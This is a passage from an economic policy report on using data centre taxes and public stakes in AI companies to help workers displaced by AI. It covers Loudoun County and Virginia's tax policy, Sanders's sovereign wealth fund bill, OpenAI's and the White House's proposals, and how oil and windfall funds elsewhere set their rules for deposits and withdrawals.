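The county warns on its website that growth in the computer tax "will plateau in the next five to 10 years." Loudoun Coalition describes a new budget strategy in which the county will slow the growth of its spending, use "excess" data centre taxes to avoid new debt, and rely more on homeowners for additional revenue. The supervisors unanimously adopted the 2027 budget, but the county got 69 percent of that year's new tax revenue from data centres, so its dependence on them is still growing. The value of taxable homes rose by only 2 percent in 2026, compared with 31 percent for commercial and industrial property. If homeowners are to supply most of the revenue growth, their tax bills will have to rise much faster.

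The supervisors have also restricted construction. In March 2025 they began to require special approval for data centres in the county's industrial districts, with exceptions for some earlier applications (Loudoun County, *Phase 1*). On 17 November 2026 they voted for a temporary pause. It lasts 10 months according to Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, but 12 according to Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. Cornfield reports that it also covers electrical substations. The pause will probably have little effect on revenue at first, because a large campus takes five years or more to build.

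Slowing data centre growth does not bring in other industries. Loudoun Coalition's *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023) found that taxes from all other Loudoun businesses, such as offices and shops, had grown by just 2 percent a year. Data centres may be part of the reason. In *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer 2025), the county's economic development director puts their value per square foot at three times that of the next most valuable use, so landowners have little reason to build offices. This resembles Dutch disease, with land instead of labour as the scarce resource. But data centres occupy less than 3 percent of the county, and demand for offices has been weak across the United States since the pandemic, so data centres don't explain all of the slow growth.

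### Many builders, few permanent jobs

JLARC reports that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. At the height of construction, about 1,500 people work on the site, but a building takes only 12 to 18 months to finish.

Consultants for JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, just over 1 percent of the state's employment. The estimate includes jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their pay. Construction accounts for 59,000 of the total, so most of these jobs last only while companies keep building. About two thirds of the industry's investment goes into equipment, which is bought mainly from companies outside Virginia.

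The jobs that do exist pay well. Data centre staff and contractors earn about $100,000 a year on average, and a fully trained electrician can earn $56 an hour without a college degree. One electricians' union in Northern Virginia has expanded its apprenticeship courses from 300 to 500 people. Electricians can use these skills in other buildings too, but they will have less work if data centre construction slows.

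Data centres are also so profitable for a county partly because they employ few people. A factory with 1,500 permanent workers would bring families who need schools and roads, while a data centre pays taxes and needs few public services. A county that judged projects by net revenue would choose the data centre, even if its residents needed the jobs more.

### The state's tax exemption

Virginia's state government gets a much worse deal than Loudoun. Since 2010 it has let large data centres buy computers and other equipment without paying sales tax. To qualify, a company generally has to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption saved companies $928.6 million in fiscal 2023, of which about $683 million would have gone to the state and the rest to local and regional governments. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) puts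 the exemption's value at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025.

JLARC estimated that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up through the exemption, slightly more than the 41 cents for Virginia's average business incentive. The exemption also creates more jobs per dollar. Companies told JLARC that it was a key factor in where they built, which is plausible because 34 states offer one. But companies have good reason to say so even if they would have come without it.

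In 2026 a dispute over the exemption delayed the state budget for months. The state Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early, while the House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep it. The legislature adjourned in March without a budget, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. In June a Senate committee suggested a fee on data centres' diesel generators instead. The final compromise kept the exemption and added the electricity tax, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). Legislators have promised to revisit the subject in January 2027.

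The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and runs from July 2026 to June 2028. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) caps the state's revenue from it at $600 million a year and requires the state to refund any excess to the companies. Revenue reaches the cap when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Virginia's data centres needed about 5 gigawatts in 2024 and were growing quickly, so further growth may soon add nothing to the state's revenue from the tax. Even $600 million is less than a third of what the exemption was worth in 2025.

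### Money with a purpose: Henrico and Saline Township

Some local governments have reserved data centre money for a particular purpose. In 2024 Henrico County, next to Richmond, used data centre taxes to set up a housing trust fund for first-time buyers who earn between 60 and 120 percent of the area's median income. The county aims to provide 750 homes in five years, and by August 2026 it had approved 472 and completed 85 sales. One buyer, a single mother studying for a nursing degree, now pays less each month than she did in rent. The fund leaves families with a lasting asset, and its progress is easy to measure against its target. But it doesn't train anyone, and a later board could end it because it is a county policy, not a contract with the companies.

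In 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer, Related Digital, sued along with the landowners, and the township settled that October. Related Digital agreed in writing to pay about $14 million, including $8 million for local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. These payments don't shrink as the computers age, but they are small for a project that costs more than $7 billion. If the township saved the whole community fund and spent 4 percent of it each year, it would have $80,000 a year, roughly enough to employ one person.

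Neither place set aside money to retrain workers, so they offer no evidence on whether data centre taxes can help people who lose jobs to AI.

### Does the money reach displaced workers?

Most data centre tax revenue probably doesn't go where AI job losses will do the most harm. About 80 percent of Virginia's data centre industry is in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax, three prosperous counties. Many software developers and government contractors there do work that AI can do, so some of the money is close to the job losses, as in the San Francisco Bay Area. But people in these counties also have more savings and more potential employers than most Americans.

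The region that once depended on tobacco has attracted call centres, whose work is highly exposed to AI, but much of its land is unsuitable for data centres. JLARC found that many struggling counties, particularly in the southwest, lack the large, flat sites near high-voltage power lines that a modern campus needs. In 2020 the state lowered the exemption's requirements for such areas to 10 jobs and $75 million of investment, but very few data centres have qualified.

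A poorer county can also benefit from data centres. Mecklenburg County, on the North Carolina border, attracted Microsoft with help from the tobacco commission because it had already prepared a suitable site, and it has used data centre taxes to build schools. AI may create more such opportunities, because companies can train models far from their customers. But data centres bring few permanent jobs, so a county's displaced clerks will benefit only if it spends the taxes on them.

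Virginia's school aid formula shares some of Loudoun's gains with other counties. It gives less aid to counties with more valuable real estate, so Loudoun's data centre buildings reduce its aid and leave more for others. But the formula ignores the value of the computers, which generate much of the revenue. The state also exempts data centres from sales tax and recovers 48 cents of each dollar it gives up, which left a cost of about $355 million in 2023. Taxpayers across Virginia covered that cost, while the property taxes went to the counties with data centres.

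The electricity tax could do more for other regions, because it goes to the state's general budget. Its $600 million a year would pay for about 75,000 places on a training programme that costs as much per person as Per Scholas, if enough good programmes and vacancies existed. But the law does not reserve any of the money for training or for regions that have lost jobs, and the tax ends after two years. Even a permanent state tax would leave out displaced workers in states with few data centres, whereas a federal stake in AI companies could pay for help anywhere in the country.

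## American proposals for a public stake in AI companies

A county can tax only the data centres on its own land, but a national fund that owned part of the AI companies could pay for help in any state. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and OpenAI all supported giving the public some kind of stake. Sanders's bill, which goes furthest, would take half of every large AI company and, by his estimate, pay each American about $1,000 a year. Payments that large would require AI companies to pay far larger dividends than they do now. The bill reserves nothing for retraining or for regions that lose jobs. None of the proposals has become law.

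| Proposal | Where the money comes from | What the public would own | Who would benefit | Who would decide | Share for skills or regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | A tax on large AI companies, paid in shares | Half of each company | Everyone, if Congress releases the money | A seven-member federal commission | None |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | To be agreed between government and AI companies | A mix of AI companies and other firms | Every citizen | Not settled | Not settled |
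| Trump administration's ideas | Shares that companies give up voluntarily | Small stakes | Children with savings accounts, or a federal fund | Not settled | None announced |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Payments from AI companies | No shares | Workers and local infrastructure | Congress | Retraining is a main purpose |

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots or very large AI models. The tax would cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the number of companies covered among the bill's practical problems. A company with other lines of business would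 have 90 days to split off its AI operations. Google would find this hard because it uses AI throughout its search engine. According to TNW (2026), the requirement would also disrupt Elon Musk's merger of the AI company xAI into SpaceX.

The companies would pay with new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, uses the example of a company with 100 shares that has to issue 100 more and give them to the government. Someone who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. The business would be worth the same as before, so the existing owners would pay for the public's half.

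Most of those owners are well off, but some are ordinary people saving for retirement. Eight large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If AI were those companies' entire business, a $100,000 retirement account that tracked the index would lose about $20,000. The actual loss would be smaller because the tax applies only to the AI part of each business.

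The tax that Sanders calls one-time would apply again whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund owns half, and the company raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It has to give the fund a free share for each one it sells. Afterwards the company is worth $110 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion of that, the fund's stake has grown to $55 billion, and the earlier private owners' stake has shrunk from $50 billion to $45 billion. These later charges could discourage investment more than the initial tax, which falls mostly on money already invested.

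A commission within the Treasury would vote the shares and choose the fund's directors on company boards. The president would nominate its seven members from lists provided by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in the companies, or work for one within five years of leaving the commission.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't include a good return among these goals or rank them, much as Alberta never ranked the aims of its oil fund. The fund's directors could legally act against a company's financial interest. Sanders wants them to have this power so they can block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. But a commission that used this power often would also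 reduce the profits meant to pay for everyone's $1,000.

### What $7 trillion could pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values the fund at $7 trillion, based on share prices in June. The United States has about 342 million people, so a 5 percent payout would be:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020 per person

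The bill does not guarantee this payment. It only authorizes spending of up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, so Congress would have to release the money, as Alaska's legislators do for their dividend. Payouts also may not require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

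Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. By comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the companies instead paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, close to the average for large US companies, the fund would have a fifth as much to spend.

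| | 5% payout | 1% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for the fund each year | $350 billion | $70 billion |
| Per person | $1,020 | $205 |
| One tenth of the cash | $35 billion | $7 billion |
| Compared with federal training vouchers ($500 million a year) | 70 times | 14 times |
| Training places at Per Scholas's cost of $8,000 | 4.4 million | 875,000 |

Congress could use the money for direct payments or for health care, education, housing and the environment. Job training could count as education, but the bill doesn't guarantee it a share. Reserving a tenth of the money for training would reduce a $1,020 payment by only about $100. It would provide $35 billion, two and a half times the roughly $14 billion that all 43 federal employment and training programmes spent in 2017, by the GAO's count.

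There are not enough good courses or vacancies to train 4.4 million people in a single year, so a sensible plan would expand training over several years and save the unspent money. Some of the money could also go to regions. If places with 10 million residents in total received $35 billion, that would be $3,500 per person a year, compared with about $65 from Virginia's tobacco fund.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It had one sponsor and had moved no further by mid-August. TNW reports that Sanders did not expect it to pass and wanted to put the idea before voters in the midterm elections. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and Trump could veto a new version.

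The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but Congress has wide power to tax, so the outcome would depend largely on whether judges accepted a claim on half a company as a tax. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property". Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sacks also warned against nationalization while Trump was himself considering public stakes.

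### OpenAI's offer and the White House talks

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April, two months before the Sanders bill. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. It could own shares in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. The government and the AI companies would decide together how to pay for it, so the companies would help set their own contribution. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and challenge them, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

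OpenAI has been more specific in private. In July the Financial Times reported that its executives had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has urged other companies to make the same offer. If Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta did so, The Fulcrum estimates that the stakes would together be worth about $800 billion. At 5 percent a year, they would pay each American about $117 annually, a little over a tenth of Sanders's figure.

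Companies may have other reasons to give up shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman wants the president's goodwill or government contracts. In a 2026 newspaper article, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI billionaires expect to get back more in favourable policies than they give away.

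Trump favours voluntary stakes over a tax. In June he said there were ideas in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner" in the industry, and that an arrangement with OpenAI could be a "beautiful thing". Vice President JD Vance indicated the same month that the White House would support taking shares in AI companies, according to Schena. This would extend an existing policy, since the administration has made about 30 investments worth $27 billion since January 2025, including stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in U.S. Steel. Income from these investments goes back to the government with no defined purpose, and Schena found no rule that would direct income from AI shares to workers who lose their jobs.

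Administration officials have disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a type of sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues a president can't create one by executive order.

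Bessent's idea has a legal obstacle. Trump Accounts may hold only funds that track the broad US stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). The U.S. Treasury agreed in 2026 to accept donations of publicly traded shares for the accounts, but the accounts could not keep OpenAI shares. The Treasury would have to sell them and buy index funds, or Congress would have to change the law. Selling would make the accounts less dependent on one company. But the accounts generally lock up the money until a child turns 18, so they would not help a clerk who loses a job at 45.

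### Plans for workers and for one state

In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed an AI Horizon Fund that leading AI companies would pay into. The fund would spend the money on retraining and other support for workers, and on infrastructure that data centres strain, such as electricity grids and water systems. It is the only one of the federal proposals designed mainly to build capacity, but Kelly's plan did not set tax rates. Because the fund would spend its income rather than hold shares, its size would depend on how much Congress made the companies pay each year.

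Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax to pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give each person investments of their own. Roll Call quotes these ideas alongside OpenAI's fund. Taxes bring in cash straight away, so they could pay for training while AI companies are still reinvesting most of what they earn. But the government would need to save some of that cash to have anything left after the boom.

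California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also promoted an equity fund, according to The Fulcrum. The state is an obvious place to try one because it has the largest AI companies and, in the Bay Area, some of the clearest signs of AI-related job losses. But if the state demanded shares, companies might move their headquarters elsewhere.

California can also collect an AI windfall without new powers, since it taxes the gains that AI employees and investors make when they sell shares. Under a rule voters approved in 2014, any capital gains taxes above 8 percent of the state's general tax revenue must go into a reserve or towards paying debts. The reserve can protect services when share prices fall, and the state drew on it for its 2024 and 2025 budgets. An equity fund would need a separate purpose, such as retraining, to add much to what the reserve already does.

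### Owning AI shares as insurance

Most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages and other personal income. If AI replaced a large share of workers, the government would therefore collect less just as more people needed help. AI companies' shares should rise in value, because some of the money employers saved on wages would become profit for the companies that sell AI. A public fund that owned these shares would therefore be worth the most when workers' losses were greatest. Growiec and colleagues' full-automation scenario supports this reasoning.

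Suppose the Sanders fund starts at $7 trillion and pays out 5 percent a year. If AI disappoints and the shares lose half their value, the payment falls to about $500 a person, but most people still have their jobs. If AI replaces 10 million workers and the shares triple, the fund pays out $1.05 trillion, or about $3,070 a person. Payments rise when more people lose their jobs, as insurance should, but $3,070 replaces only 5 percent of a lost $60,000 salary. The same $1.05 trillion would come to $105,000 for each displaced worker, but equal payments send nearly all of it to people who haven't been displaced.

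The shares might also fail to rise even as workers lose their jobs to AI. Competition between AI developers could push prices so low that most of the gain went to the firms that use AI and to their customers, leaving the fund with little. OpenAI's version handles this better because its fund would also own companies that use AI.

A fall in AI shares could also reduce the fund's payments when workers need them. In October and November 2026 the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Reuters linked the worst day of the sell-off in November partly to investors' worries about the returns on AI spending. A fall of that size would take the Sanders fund from $7 trillion to $5.25 trillion and the yearly payment from $1,020 to about $770, but young workers in exposed occupations would not have found it any easier to get a job in those two months.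 The Congressional Research Service also notes a view that disappointing returns on AI could make a recession more likely. In that case people would lose jobs because the AI boom had ended, and their payments would shrink at the same time.

Sanders's office has answered that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the public would bear half of any loss, and by then families might be relying on the payments. The bill also does little to soften a fall. It bases each year's payout on the fund's average value that year, while Alaska uses a five-year average. And the fund would keep its AI shares, because payouts couldn't force a sale and selling would give up the votes Sanders wants.

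A broader portfolio would be safer, but an American index fund would still have more than two fifths of its money in technology companies involved in AI. It would therefore protect much better against the failure of one AI company than against the end of the AI boom. Foreign shares and bonds would help more, but each dollar the fund moves out of AI also weakens its insurance against job losses caused by AI.

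### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owned AI shares would profit when AI companies grew, including when they grew by replacing workers faster. Even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Sanders and Schneier expect this financial interest to make officials weaken regulations, suppress competition and encourage AI even where it works badly. DeHaven makes a related point about neutrality, since the government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

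Suppose regulators are considering a safety rule that would reduce the value of the taxed companies by 5 percent. Under the Sanders bill, those companies would be worth about $14 trillion, so the fund would lose $350 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $50 a person. The rule might still be well worth having, but its opponents could tell every voter how much money they would lose.

Supporters of public ownership can reasonably answer that the government already profits from the companies it regulates. It takes 21 percent of their taxable profits, and few people consider that a reason to abolish corporate tax. Sanders and Schneier prefer an energy tax on data centres, citing a proposal by Senator Elizabeth Warren. That tax has the same problem, because it would raise more money as data centres used more power. Their comparison with Norway also applies to taxes as much as to shares.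 They say that Norway's fund has not made oil companies greener and that dependence on those companies has held back the government's climate policy. But the fund owns only small stakes in foreign oil companies, and most of Norway's dependence comes from taxing oil companies and owning oil fields.

Ownership differs from a tax on each year's profit because shares also give the government a claim on the profits that investors expect in future. A rumour of tighter regulation would therefore reduce the fund's value the same day.

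Sanders's plan relies on the commission to manage this conflict, since its directors must promote worker welfare and safety even when this hurts the company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that its wealth should benefit everyone. He adds that a purely financial stake like Altman's would not let the public reject a harmful product. A commission with that power could restrain the companies, but the quality of its decisions would depend on the politicians who chose its members.

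A critique from the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford University, traces this worry to the start of Social Security, the federal pension system. In the 1930s policymakers debated whether to invest its reserves in company shares. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported the system, and many supporters of the New Deal feared that this would give Washington too much power over business. Congress limited the reserves to government bonds, and within four years it had largely given up on building a big reserve.

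Hoover's article accepts that better institutions can reduce the danger. Its main example is the board that has invested Canada's public pension money since 1997 and now manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process chooses the directors for their expertise, the board appoints its own managers, and changing the law requires broad agreement between the national government and the provinces. The Sanders commission would have less protection. If one party controlled both houses, its leaders would write the lists for all seven seats, although no more than four members could belong to that party. The bill lets the president dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but in recent years the Supreme Court has been reducing Congress's power to protect officials this way.

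The Canadian board also has a simpler job, because it invests pension contributions to earn a return and doesn't have to decide whether a company should release a product or lay off its staff. Policymakers who wanted both public wealth and public control of AI could separate the two by having a fund that held shares without voting them and a regulator that had no part in the fund. The government would still gain from higher share prices, but the officials making decisions about safety would not also manage the investment.

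Critics also worry about competition and innovation. American Action Forum points out that US law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, whereas the fund would place directors at all the large AI companies. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but this would be hard to enforce when all its directors had the same goals. The Hoover article argues that AI, unlike oil, depends on companies continuing to innovate, so taking half their value could shrink the wealth the government hoped to share. This argument is stronger against a 50 percent tax, especially one that applies to new investment, than against a 5 percent stake offered voluntarily.

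Sanders and Schneier would instead pursue the public interest through a "public option," in which public institutions build and run AI models that private companies have to match or beat. They cite the example of Apertus, a model that researchers at Swiss universities built with public computers. Apertus performs worse than the leading companies' models. A public model would not fund retraining, but it would give the government influence over AI without a financial interest in the companies' share prices.

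### What the polls asked

Schena reports that about seven in ten people in a June 2026 survey supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. In Schena's version of the question, such a fund "invests surplus state revenues for long-term savings and economic stability", but the article does not name the pollster, so respondents may have heard different wording.

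If they did hear that explanation, it probably helped the proposal, because most people like savings and stability. But it doesn't fit the Sanders plan, whose assets would come from private shareholders, not surplus revenue. The question also left out the possible effect on retirement accounts and the government's seats on company boards. Support might fall if pollsters mentioned these, although it would have to fall a long way to lose a majority. Hoover's article, which opposes the bill, also cites polling in which most American workers supported some form of AI investment fund or dividend, which could include anything from a 5 percent stake to half of every company.

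Neither result shows how people would want to spend the money. A more useful poll would ask them to choose between $1,020 a year for themselves and $918 a year with the other $102 going to retraining. Their answers might depend on whether payments had already begun. Alaskans have defended their yearly dividend more fiercely than the savings that fund it, so Congress would probably find it easier to reserve a share for retraining before the first payments than to reduce the payments later.

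## Which rules separate the funds that built capacity

Rules for deposits and withdrawals largely explain which funds still have money, but they explain much less about which places gained new industries or skills. According to Rietveld, Alaska's savings in 2020 were 10 to 15 times its yearly operating budget, while Norway's were only five to six times its own. Yet Norway has the broader economy, which it built mostly through policies older than its fund. Rules about which projects a fund pays for matter more for lasting capacity, but there is less evidence about them.

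The first table compares the funds' rules. It includes the Future Ireland Fund, which saves part of the tax that Ireland collects from foreign multinationals.

| Fund | What goes in | What may come out | What it invests in | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | All net oil and gas income | About 3% a year, for the general budget | Foreign shares, bonds and property | Parliament sets the budget; the central bank invests |
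| Alaska | At least 25% of mineral royalties | Up to 5% a year, for dividends and services | A mixed commercial portfolio | Legislators divide the draw; a state corporation invests |
| Nauru's first trust | Part of phosphate revenue | No effective limit | Mostly property abroad | The government |
| Botswana | Foreign currency the central bank can spare | No general rule, but the budget reserved diamond revenue for investment | Foreign shares and bonds | The central bank |
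| Abu Dhabi (Mubadala) | Government capital and its own profits | No fixed limit | 24% at home, the rest abroad | A board chaired by a member of the ruling family |
| Saudi Arabia (PIF) | State transfers, state shares and borrowing | No fixed limit | 76% at home | The crown prince chairs the board |
| Minnesota's Iron Range | Part of a tax on each ton of ore | Mainly earnings, with many exceptions | Loans and grants in the region | A regional agency, with legislators approving its budget |
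| Kentucky | Half of the coal tax | All of it, as it arrived | County projects | State legislators and counties |
| Brazil's oil towns | Royalties based on location | No general savings rule | Local services and building | Mayors and councils |
| Virginia's tobacco fund | Half of the settlement payments, sold early for cash | At first up to 15% of the principal a year | Grants in the region | A commission with many legislators |
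| North Carolina's Golden LEAF | Half of the settlement payments, until 2013 | Grants its board chooses | An endowment, plus rural grants | A nonprofit outside the state government |
| Loudoun County | Whatever the supervisors decide | Money to cover revenue shortfalls | A cash reserve | Elected supervisors |
| South Korea | Tax above a trend or above the budget forecast | No yearly limit, but parliament approves the plan | Projects at home and a reserve | The budget ministry and parliament |
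| Ireland | 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035 | Nothing before 2041 | Global shares and bonds | The state's debt agency; parliament votes on withdrawals |

South Korea's fund has not opened and Ireland's has not paid anything out, so neither has results yet. For the other funds, there is no good evidence on whether displaced workers' earnings recovered. The second table covers the other three tests.

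| Fund | Did income outside the windfall industry grow? | Was the spending additional? | Did the gain outlast the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes, mostly through other policies | Impossible to tell | The fund probably will |
| Alaska | A little | Partly, since oil money also replaced the income tax | The fund should last, but the state has no broad tax |
| Nauru | No | No sign of it | No |
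| Botswana | Yes, but with few new industries | Largely, in the early decades | Roads and schools did, most savings did not |
| Abu Dhabi | Yes, most clearly in aluminium | Unclear | Money still flowing |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, but oil money pays for much of it | Unclear | Money still flowing |
| Iron Range | Less than in comparable parts of the state | Often not | An engineering degree and a few firms have |
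| Kentucky | Little | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Brazil's oil towns | No clear gain | Reported spending rose, services barely improved | Little to preserve |
| Virginia | The region stayed as far behind | Partly | The broadband network has |
| North Carolina | Unproven | Partly | The endowment and training centres have |
| Loudoun County | Slowly | Partly, since much of it paid for tax cuts | Money still flowing |

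Most of these places differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Norway had a competent civil service before it found oil, while Nauru had a tiny population and one industry. The best evidence comes from comparing funds under the same government, or similar neighbours that chose different rules.

### Deposits, and the borrowing that can undo them

Alaska saves a fixed share of revenue, South Korea saves revenue above a trend, and Ireland saves a fixed share of national output. Suppose an industry pays a government 10 billion in a normal year, 30 billion in a boom year and 4 billion in a slump year. The trend is 10 billion, and the fixed share of output comes to 2.5 billion a year. The three rules would save the following amounts.

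| Revenue (billions) | 25% of revenue | Everything above trend | Fixed share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year: 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Boom: 30 | 7.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Slump: 4 | 1 | Pays out 6 | 2.5 |

Only the trend rule keeps ordinary spending steady, at 10 billion in all three years. It needs an honest estimate of the trend and a government that leaves the savings alone. Chile kept its savings while Nigeria emptied a similar account, so the design alone can't explain Chile's success.

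The evidence for legally protecting deposits is stronger, because New Mexico has two funds with different protections under the same voters and legislature. The state's constitution requires saving in its oldest permanent fund. Only ordinary law protected deposits into its severance tax fund, which received far less than legislators had intended.

Ireland sets its deposits as a share of GDP, so it doesn't have to estimate the windfall. In a debate published by the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, the minister explained that the government would pay in 0.8 percent of GDP each year until 2035. This made the deposit predictable, but not tied to the size of the windfall. In 2025 the finance department counted €18.4 billion of corporation tax as excess, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026). That year the fund received €4.1 billion and a smaller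 fund for infrastructure and climate received €2 billion, according to *Future Ireland Funds* by the NTMA, the state agency that manages Ireland's debt and both funds. Together the deposits came to a third of the excess.

The deposits also don't limit what the government spends. From 2026 to 2030 it plans to add €75.9 billion to its public funds, including those for social insurance and training, but it expects budget surpluses of only about €31 billion. It will borrow to help cover the difference, and its debt will rise by about €30 billion. The council forecasts that the surplus will fall from 25 percent of corporation tax receipts in 2026 to 4 percent in 2029. Seamus Coffey, who chairs the council, said the missing money is not in the funds because the government has spent it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ifac*.

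In July, finance minister Simon Harris defended borrowing for the funds while the NTMA was warning that the yearly interest bill would double to about €6 billion (The Irish Times, *Harris defends likely borrowing for funds even as Irish interest bill*, 2026). In October he was preparing to add a further €1 billion to the Future Ireland Fund (Burne, *Harris set to add further €1bn to Future Ireland Fund*, 2026). But the council estimated that, under that month's budget, the government planned to spend about six of every seven euros of corporation tax (The Irish Times, *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns*, 2026).

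The savings still help. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council expects the state's financial assets minus its debts to improve from nearly −50 percent of national income in 2022 to about −10 percent in 2030, assuming the Future Ireland Fund earns more than 7 percent a year. But the underlying budget is weakening. Without the windfall, the government would now have a deficit of about €11 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026), and the council expects that gap to reach €21 billion by 2030. Ireland's five main public funds could hold €134 billion by then, enough to cover the gap for a little over six years if the windfall disappeared entirely and the government could spend every euro.

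If Ireland had saved its whole tax windfall since 2015, it would have had about €130 billion by October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Norway knows when its tax windfall will end. Ireland doesn’t* (2026). The Future Ireland Fund held €12.7 billion at the end of 2025.

A deposit rule does little unless something also limits the rest of the budget. Nauru borrowed against its savings, Botswana ran large deficits while passing its own budget test, and South Korea is borrowing while it fills its reserve. Norway's rule limits the gap between ordinary spending and ordinary revenue, so the government can't get around it by borrowing more. Norway's parties also agree to respect the rule, and the same rule could fail in a country without such agreement.

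### Spending limits and substitution

Limiting annual withdrawals to a percentage of a fund's value is a good way to preserve the fund, but it doesn't direct the money towards building capacity. Norway and Alaska both spend most of what they withdraw on current services and payments.

Ireland chose a stricter limit. According to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *The Future Ireland Fund* (2023), nobody can withdraw money before 2041, withdrawals can't take the fund below its capital, and parliament has to approve them. After that, the government can spend the money on anything (NTMA, *Future Ireland Fund*). The fund is meant to help with the costs of an ageing population, so it would be unfair to expect it to help displaced workers. But an AI fund that also allowed no withdrawals before 2041 couldn't help a 23-year-old who can't find a first job in 2026 until that person was 38.

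Ireland has broken a lock like this one before. In 2001 it set up a pension reserve fund with yearly deposits of 1 percent of national income and a ban on withdrawals before 2025. After the 2008 banking crash, parliament changed the law, and the government put about €21 billion of the fund into two failing banks. The money was at least available in an emergency, but the case shows that a majority can remove a lock set in ordinary law. Alaska's constitutional lock on its fund's principal, by contrast, has held for almost 50 years.

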